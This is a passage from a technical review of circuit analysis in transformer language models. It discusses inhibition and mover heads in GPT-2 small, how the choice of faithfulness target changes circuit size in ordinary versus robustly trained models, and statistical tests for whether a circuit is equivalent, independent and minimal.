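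The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects, but they attended to all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. The IOI diagram implies that pointing them at the wrong colours should make the mover heads ignore those colours. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
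|---|---|
| none | 49.6% |
| negative mover head | 78.1% |
| three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. The gain in accuracy is the less informative part of the result, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so its effect doesn't depend on influencing any later head.

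The better evidence for the arrow comes from the mover heads. On prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the intervention lowered these heads' attention to the wrong colours by an average of 8.7% and raised their attention to the right colour by 2.7%. The mover heads' contribution to the answer roughly tripled. These changes would be expected if the arrow from inhibition heads to mover heads is correct, and this task was not used to find the arrow. They do not prove that the connection is direct, because other heads could also have responded to the intervention. Path patching from the redirected inhibition heads into the mover heads' queries would settle whether it is.

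### How the faithfulness target affects circuit size

Many automatic searches rank edges, and the researcher adds edges from the ranking until the circuit reaches a chosen level of faithfulness. That level can determine which of two models seems to have the simpler circuit. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text. One was trained normally, and the other was also trained on inputs with small changes chosen to raise its loss, which made it more robust to such changes. Both still solved more than 99% of IOI prompts.

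Elimadi ranked the edges with EAP-IG, the method that averages gradients between two runs, and recorded the first circuit size that reached each target:

| Faithfulness target | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% the ordinary model has the smaller circuit, but at 90% the robust model's circuit is a quarter the size of the ordinary model's. Elimadi tried only certain sizes, so a tie means that both models reached the target within the same interval. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and in a pair trained on different text. The ordinary model's advantage at 70% is less reliable, because in that pair the robust model had the smaller circuit at 70%.

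These counts are upper limits on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. A circuit of 16,000 edges contains about half the graph, and the ordinary model may need that many only because EAP-IG ranked a few important edges very low. Khadka's results with the same method suggest that this happens. The comparison therefore reflects both how simple each model's circuit is and how well EAP-IG works on that model.

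Percentages from different papers may also use different scales. Elimadi's zero point is the model's score when every edge carries its counterfactual value:

faithfulness = [F(circuit) − F(counterfactual)] / [F(model) − F(counterfactual)]

The counterfactual prompts swap the two names. Suppose this changes the logit difference from 3.5 to −3.5. A circuit with no preference between the names has a logit difference of 0, which is 50% on a scale from −3.5 to 3.5 but 0% on the scale that Wang and colleagues used, which runs from 0 to 3.5. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.8 is 90% faithful on the first scale and 80% on the second. It is safer to report the logit differences themselves, along with the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

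### Statistical tests and rival circuits

Choosing a target is partly a matter of taste. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces it with statistical tests of three properties:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should have the same chance of outperforming each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
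- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should change its performance significantly. The test uses "inflated" circuits, which contain extra edges, for comparison, and corrects for the number of edges it examines.

The minimality test addresses a weakness in the 1% criterion for the IOI heads. Removing almost any edge changes the output a little, so it is more useful to compare that change with the effect of removing an edge that there is no reason to include in the circuit. The correction for multiple comparisons also matters, because if a researcher tests 48 unnecessary edges at the usual 5% level, two or three of them will look significant by chance.

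The equivalence test also has a flaw, because a circuit can pass it without matching the model on any prompt. For example, a circuit whose logit difference is twice the model's on half of the prompts and zero on the other half outperforms the model exactly half the time, so it meets the criterion. Given the spread that Miller and colleagues found in the IOI circuit, anyone who uses this test should also report how far the circuit is from the model on individual prompts.

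More than one circuit can pass the same tests. The smaller IOI circuit, which omits the backup and negative name movers, is an alternative to the 26-head version. It did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but the worst-case search found similarly large failures in both. The two circuits share their main route and differ in which heads are added to it.

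When rival circuits pass their tests equally well, as with the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the edges they share have stronger support. An edge found in only one circuit needs to be tested in the full model, both alone and together with the edges that replace it in the rival circuit.
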